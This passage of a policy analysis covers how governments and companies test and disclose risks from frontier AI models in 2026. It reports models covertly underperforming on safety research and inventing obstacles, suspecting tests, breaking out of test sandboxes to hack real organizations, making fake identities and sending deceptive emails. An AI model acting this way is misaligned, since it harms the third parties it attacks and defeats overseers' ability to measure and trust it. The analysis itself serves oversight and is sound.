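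"State-of-the-art" is also an awkward standard. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and officials to interpret it differently, and thought that Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit their models. If officials take the phrase literally, the threshold will rise as models improve. In two years, a model as capable as today's best would no longer be state of the art, but it would be just as useful to a criminal unless defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

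Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model after a bad test result but can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models. The exemption does spare American companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders, as Nolan observes, although some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models anyway, and CAISI can test their open-weight models after release.

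Models that a company keeps for itself may never reach the testers. The window in the June order depends on a planned release, and a company that uses a model only to speed up its own research isn't planning one. The developer may volunteer such a model, and CAISI has tested unreleased ones, but officials can't press a company to submit a model they don't know about.

### A clock tied to release

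Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March. Its engineers start using the model in April to write code and run experiments. The company submits the model on August 1 and gives it to trusted partners on August 31. The government first examines the model almost five months after training ended and four months after the developer began using it. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required the company to report a large enough training run up to six months before the run began.

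In this example, the reported limit on employees' access would apply only in August. It might stop the developer from using the model while officials test it, but by then the model could already have contributed to its successor.

Testing a nearly finished version makes sense because developers keep refining a model through reinforcement learning, so an early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished product. A government should test the final version to learn what customers will get, and test checkpoints too if it wants early warning. Charnock and colleagues suggest new scores at least every 90 days, which would work better for early warning than a single test before launch.

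The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a company could offer the government five days and still be taking part. Companies also face uncertainty because nobody has published when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. De Mooy argues that developers should be free to release a model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

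### Can a company say no?

The administration couldn't have created a licensing system by executive order alone, according to Just Security, an online law journal. It would have needed to rely on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or get a new one from Congress. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

In practice, the companies with the strongest models have reason not to refuse. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. They had just seen the government take two Anthropic models off the market.

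Critics with different politics have reached much the same conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Cato calls it "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the supposedly voluntary program was involuntary preapproval, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objects to doing so arbitrarily and after the fact.

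The critics seem to be right about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company that expects punishment for refusing isn't making a free choice, whatever the order's wording. Less powerful developers still have a free choice, mostly because the government isn't interested in their models yet.

A company that fears a ban is more likely to hand over its next flagship model, but it may also become more careful about showing officials early prototypes or discussing ambiguous results, since either could delay a launch. Anthropic's experience probably added to that caution, if it really did cooperate with the testers and lose its models anyway. A law could also make companies cautious, but it could set deadlines, protect what they disclose and let them appeal.

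### When a model does worse in tests

A test can give the wrong result if the model suspects it is being tested, even when the developer is willing and the tester is skilled. UK AISI measured this evaluation awareness in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

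That percentage makes good behavior harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic also put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, to see whether it would use credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

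Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may be quicker to suspect a trap. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which is weak evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

Tests of ability can also go wrong. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. The company then compared the model's work on matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.

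Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing, a drop of more than a third associated with the framing alone. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI found that Astra's gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts and had grown during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause. For many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. Astra instead did worse work without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this.

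OpenAI's experiment used research tasks, so it gives no direct evidence about how Astra performs in a government hacking test. But writing code to break into a computer could plausibly raise similar doubts. If a model openly refuses, the testers know they have not measured its ability and can ask the developer for a version that complies. But if it quietly does poor work, they may mistake the low score for the limit of its ability, and the NSA might then decide that the model falls below the threshold.

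Testers could borrow OpenAI's method and give a model equivalent tasks under different descriptions. A large gap between the scores would be a reason to distrust the lower one. They could also compare the model's test results with the work it does for the developer's own engineers. Both checks take time and need the developer's help, and neither would catch a model that held back everywhere. Success in a hacking test is good evidence that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

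### What Britain gets by asking

Britain controls no leading AI developer. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI nevertheless tests the strongest American models, sometimes before release, as it did with Mythos 5.2. Its annual budget is about eight times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, which implies around $80 million.

Testers can get deep access to models. During the July tests with the classifiers off, the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviors, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The tests revealed behavior that a test with the usual safeguards might have missed, but they also exposed outsiders to the models. The institute is now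 building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behavior earlier.

UK AISI published these findings after its American counterpart had stopped publishing. For now, the public is more likely to find an official assessment of a new American model from the British government than from the American one.

Developers probably cooperate with Britain because it can afford to provide skilled testing, which is useful to them. But they can stop cooperating, and Washington can prevent them from continuing. The June export controls were aimed at foreign users. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the August framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose early access to exactly the models that the NSA considers most dangerous. Countries that can't offer developers similar expertise would also lose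 out, since they depend on what Britain publishes.

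## What companies disclosed on their own in 2026: faster AI research and break-ins during tests

Officials who can't test a model can still read what its developer publishes. In 2026, the leading companies published a lot of information that no federal rule required, some of it embarrassing. Anthropic disclosed how much AI was speeding up its own research, and it emerged that models from four companies had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

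Unlike a break-in, a speed-up in research has no specific date or victim, so the company has to decide how to measure it and when it becomes worth reporting.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August edition described Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. A government that followed only released models would not have known that Model 2 existed. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and admitted to an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is'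 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The report also covered AI's effect on Anthropic's research. The company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects improvement in its models' overall abilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

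METR, the evaluation group, read a private version in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

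Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean the company was clearly short of the threshold, and no one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the previous report, from February, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

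### What METR could measure from inside

For its own assessment, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

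The evaluators' main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They found that the company's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on about two and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training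 compute did not explain it. Much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing even this much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

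A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight:

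speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from a different figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some colleagues disagreed. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different months and kinds of help. But an official would struggle to choose between "more than two" and "about ten" without seeing the company's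 data.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and METR's table would help Congress decide what to ask for.

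Other reviews have had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that it was written.

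Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk of AI agents going rogue inside developers. But the November assessment covered only Anthropic, so a government can learn little from it about how fast research is speeding up at other companies.

### What Anthropic told investors

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the registration document for its planned public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. On November 10 it amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

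| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Estimated speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's S-1 | "May imminently meet" the threshold of 2 |
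| November 5 | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| November 10 | Amended S-1 | Threshold met, on expected progress |

Anthropic changed its assessment of the threshold from "not yet" to "met" in 88 days. Research probably did get faster in that time, but the threshold's wording also matters, because the company can meet it by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed. If the July models had already met the threshold, as METR says they may have, the public learned of it almost four months late.

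Companies write an S-1 more carefully than a blog post because investors can sue over it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can claim damages if the document misstated something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can't defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a strong reason to question the engineers before signing.

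An investor suing over a misleading blog post would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. California's SB 53 also bars covered developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Liability also leads companies to list everything that might go wrong, so a typical prospectus contains pages of warnings that reveal little about what the company expects. Anthropic's change from "may" to "met" is more informative than a new warning would have been. The law also protects investors rather than the public. When a company sells shares, it has to disclose what would matter to a buyer, but a privately owned developer may never file anything.

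### Break-ins during tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability by disabling its usual safeguards and running it on a network that is supposed to be simulated or sealed off. In several tests in 2026, the network was neither, or the model found a way out.

The case that brought the others to light involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed OpenAI prototype. During a test on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, the models searched for the answers in datasets held by Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, spread over roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, took two days to end it, and announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. About ten days after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own, according to a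 Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three break-ins that Anthropic found after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. The main cause was a misconfiguration that left the test machines connected to the internet.

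| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a real system during a test |
| April | The earliest of the three other Claude break-ins takes place |
| July 11 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its search and stops its hacking tests |
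| July 27 | Anthropic notifies affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public about three break-ins |
| August 4 | UK AISI reports unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests |
| August | CNN reports that a Meta model hacked another company during testing |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes its account of the January case |
| September | The Indian Express reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies |

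The delays differ enormously.

| Case | From event to public disclosure | From discovery to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the attacker's identity | At most 10 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 3 to 4 months | 7 days |
| Anthropic, January case | 7 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| UK AISI's July tests | Less than 5 weeks | Less than 5 weeks |

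Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew that anything had happened. A legal deadline wouldn't have shortened that part, since deadlines such as New York's 72-hour limit start when the company learns of an incident. A requirement to search test records regularly would have done more to shorten it.

Victims can't be relied on to report break-ins either. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed either, the other companies might have started their searches much later, or not at all.

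Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case because it left out a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside group, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was very wide, but a government might reasonably want someone to check a sample without relying on Claude to judge its own conduct.

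The British government learned of the Mythos 5 incident before the public did because its institute was running the tests. US officials may have had private warnings about the other cases, but no federal rule required companies to report them, and California had decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. Federal officials therefore learned of these cases when they were publicly announced, if not earlier.

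A bill in Congress would leave much of this disclosure voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, would require developers to report a short list of serious events, but only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. All the break-ins in the timeline happened during tests. The bill's draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so its sponsors may not have had such cases in mind.

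### OpenAI's pauses

The Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to slow its own work. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and preliminary evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability set in the company's safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

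OpenAI went further in a second pause, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, almost seven weeks after the pause ended. An official who relied on that post would not have known about the pause while it was happening, when it might have been useful to ask what the model had done.

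The post describes OpenAI's current precautions. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and researchers can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

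A government that knows these details can ask better questions. An inspector could request a drill and time it, or ask how often the automatic stop has been triggered. Without that access, the government has to rely on the company's figure of 35 seconds.

During the second pause, OpenAI argued for written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes the goal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but concedes that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous. Even a rough safety case would be useful to officials, because the company would have to write it while the model was still in training.

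### How much system cards reveal

Announcements like these tend to follow an accident or an outside investigation, but system cards appear more regularly. A developer usually publishes one with a new model, describing the tests it ran, what the model could do and which safeguards it added. The best cards run to hundreds of pages and let outside experts question the methods as well as the conclusions. System cards sometimes cover the developer's own research too. For example, the Opus 5.5 card included the estimate that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast.

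But companies publish cards only when they release a model, so a model kept inside the company doesn't normally get one. That is why readers learned about Model 2, an internal model, from Anthropic's risk report.

Companies have also published model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, telling TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card six weeks later. These are long delays if the card is meant to let others check a model before millions of people use it. The GPT-4.1 case is more awkward for governments because OpenAI decided for itself whether its model was important enough to need a card.

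State and European laws now require some of this disclosure, and OpenAI explains how it complies in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the company's own Preparedness Framework, this document relies on compute thresholds set in law. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so its cards for them go beyond what California requires.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before. Among the companies in this section, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall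 in the average overstates how much any one developer reduced its disclosure.

These scores are of limited use to a government tracking dangerous capabilities. The index also covers topics such as training data, and IBM can score 95 without building anything close to the most capable models. The low scores on training compute are more relevant, because compute is one of the facts the old reporting rule would have collected.

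### How true statements can mislead

These disclosures can mislead officials without being false, most simply by leaving things out. A company that has not looked for break-ins can truthfully say it knows of none, just like a company that looked and found none. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because they contained alarming information that the company had no duty to reveal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* bases this favorable view on the presumption that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of a voluntary report cannot check.

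The choice of measure can have a larger effect than any omission. Anthropic's first three break-ins involved six out of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs in the British tests, or about one in five. Quoting either rate alone can mislead, and the two aren't comparable, since the British testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and the lower rate covers several models and many different tasks. An official would want to know how often a given model misbehaved when it had internet access.

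A company can report its research speed through lines of code, the share of work led by AI agents, survey answers or benchmark progress, and switch between them when a trend becomes uncomfortable. Officials could make this harder by asking for the same few measures every quarter, along with past data. They can ask without a law, but a company can then decline.

Readers can spot redactions more easily than omissions if the reviewer can mark what was removed. Redactions can still distort a report, because the company may remove the most alarming evidence and leave the ambiguous parts. METR reduced that risk by keeping the right to share its highest-level conclusions.

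Timing is harder to judge from outside. On July 20, OpenAI published a post about failures in long-running models that had led it to pause limited internal access. The next day, it identified its models as the Hugging Face attackers. According to Agentpedia, an online reference site, the July 20 post contained no complete timeline of the Hugging Face incident. Perhaps the company was still confirming what had happened. By July 24, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report once the review was complete, Fortune reported. A company has good reason to delay a full account until its investigation is finished, but it can still tell officials the basic facts in the meantime.

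Companies have other legitimate reasons for withholding information. Details of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a hacked organization may not want its name published. As with trade secrets, these reasons justify withholding information from the public more than from a government that can keep it confidential.

Companies also worry about punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins before Meta and Google confirmed theirs, and in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. The agency may have been right to investigate, but the subpoenas could make developers less willing to disclose problems they find in their records next year. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for governments to set common transparency rules, or "harmonized frameworks". Large developers may like such rules out of self-interest,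 for example to avoid a different law in every state, but the rules would also make honesty less risky, because competitors would have to disclose the same things.

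## Measuring models from public benchmarks: DeepSeek and Llama 4

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with access can test it, so officials no longer have to rely on the developer's account. Testing after release is often the only option for foreign models, since a Chinese company, for example, has little reason to give American testers access before launch.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts can answer and most other people can't. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to fix reported problems in real software and is scored on whether the repaired code works. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward turning each one into a working attack.

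### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for tracking AI progress only for a short time. Most models score close to zero on a hard new test, and a year or two later the best ones score close to 100%. At either extreme, models of different ability get nearly the same score. Researchers who want to follow AI for longer combine many benchmarks into one scale.

They borrowed the method from school testing, where it is called item response theory. A student's results depend on the student's ability and on the difficulty of each question, and a computer can estimate both from a large enough table of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) treats models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

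chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. If a 2024 model and a 2026 model have no test in common, we can still compare them through a third model that shares tests with each.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used to measure Anthropic's progress, works in much the same way but fits whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It also accounts for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. The units have no meaning of their own, so an official can learn from a score of 160 that a model is better than GPT-5, but not what it can do.

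METR's own scale measures models in time, a more intuitive unit. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A year later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough that the model failed at them, and developers have since built stronger models.

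A model with a 14-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for 14 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the first evaluation that September, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

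Much of the evaluation concerned security. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals). Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

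The jailbreaking figures are useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to what a determined criminal could do. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone who runs the models themselves can remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The announcement was also openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said that "American AI dominates". The scores may still be accurate, but a reader could reasonably want to see how the testers chose their benchmarks.

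CAISI dealt with this better in its next major test of DeepSeek. It committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on them in April 2026, and published the results on May 1. These are some of the scores.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
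| PortBench (software, secret) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly secret) | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined scale | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

On the combined scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

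DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The center has since tested several more Chinese models. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments, but it has continued to publish on Chinese models.

| Model | Release | Government results published | Main finding |
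| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | July 8 | Level with GPT-5.2 overall, six months behind; level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, four months behind |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 16, 2026; weights due by July 27 | July 23 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Announced August 14, 2026; weights due two weeks later | September 17 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

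Testing an open-weight model takes some care. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores dropped by 5 to 10%. A hostile or careless tester could easily have left out the prompt and understated the model's ability.

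The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company that had them would be harder to break into.

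On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of success. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Moonshot had presented its model rather differently. On the 35 benchmarks that the company published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

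### How solid is a lag in months?

A lag is easy to understand, which is probably why politicians like it. A tester calculates it by finding the American model with a score similar to the tested model's and counting the months between their release dates. The result can look more precise than it is.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek V4's score. GPT-5 scored roughly 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 about eight months later, so the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month, and 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But DeepSeek V4 appeared two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's, a difference about twelve times the margin of error.

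CAISI's choice of tests is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI made it before seeing the results, but it still involves judgment. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave five fields equal weight and measured two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with one new test each. It estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the questions.

The July evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. CAISI ran eight of the same benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and on seven of them the models scored within about two percentage points of each other. On the eighth, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher. Yet CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 level with a model four months older than GPT-5.2. Some of that difference may reflect GLM-5.2's better hacking. But in the later evaluation CAISI also left out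 the abstract puzzles, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, so the two lags are not strictly comparable.

Other measurements give other answers:

- UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer attacks. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.
- Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Capabilities Index that covers only hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.
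- The think tank CNAS estimated 3 to 12 months across all fields, according to a Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

The House committees concluded that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied partly on Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Barry's estimate of the lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the American models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

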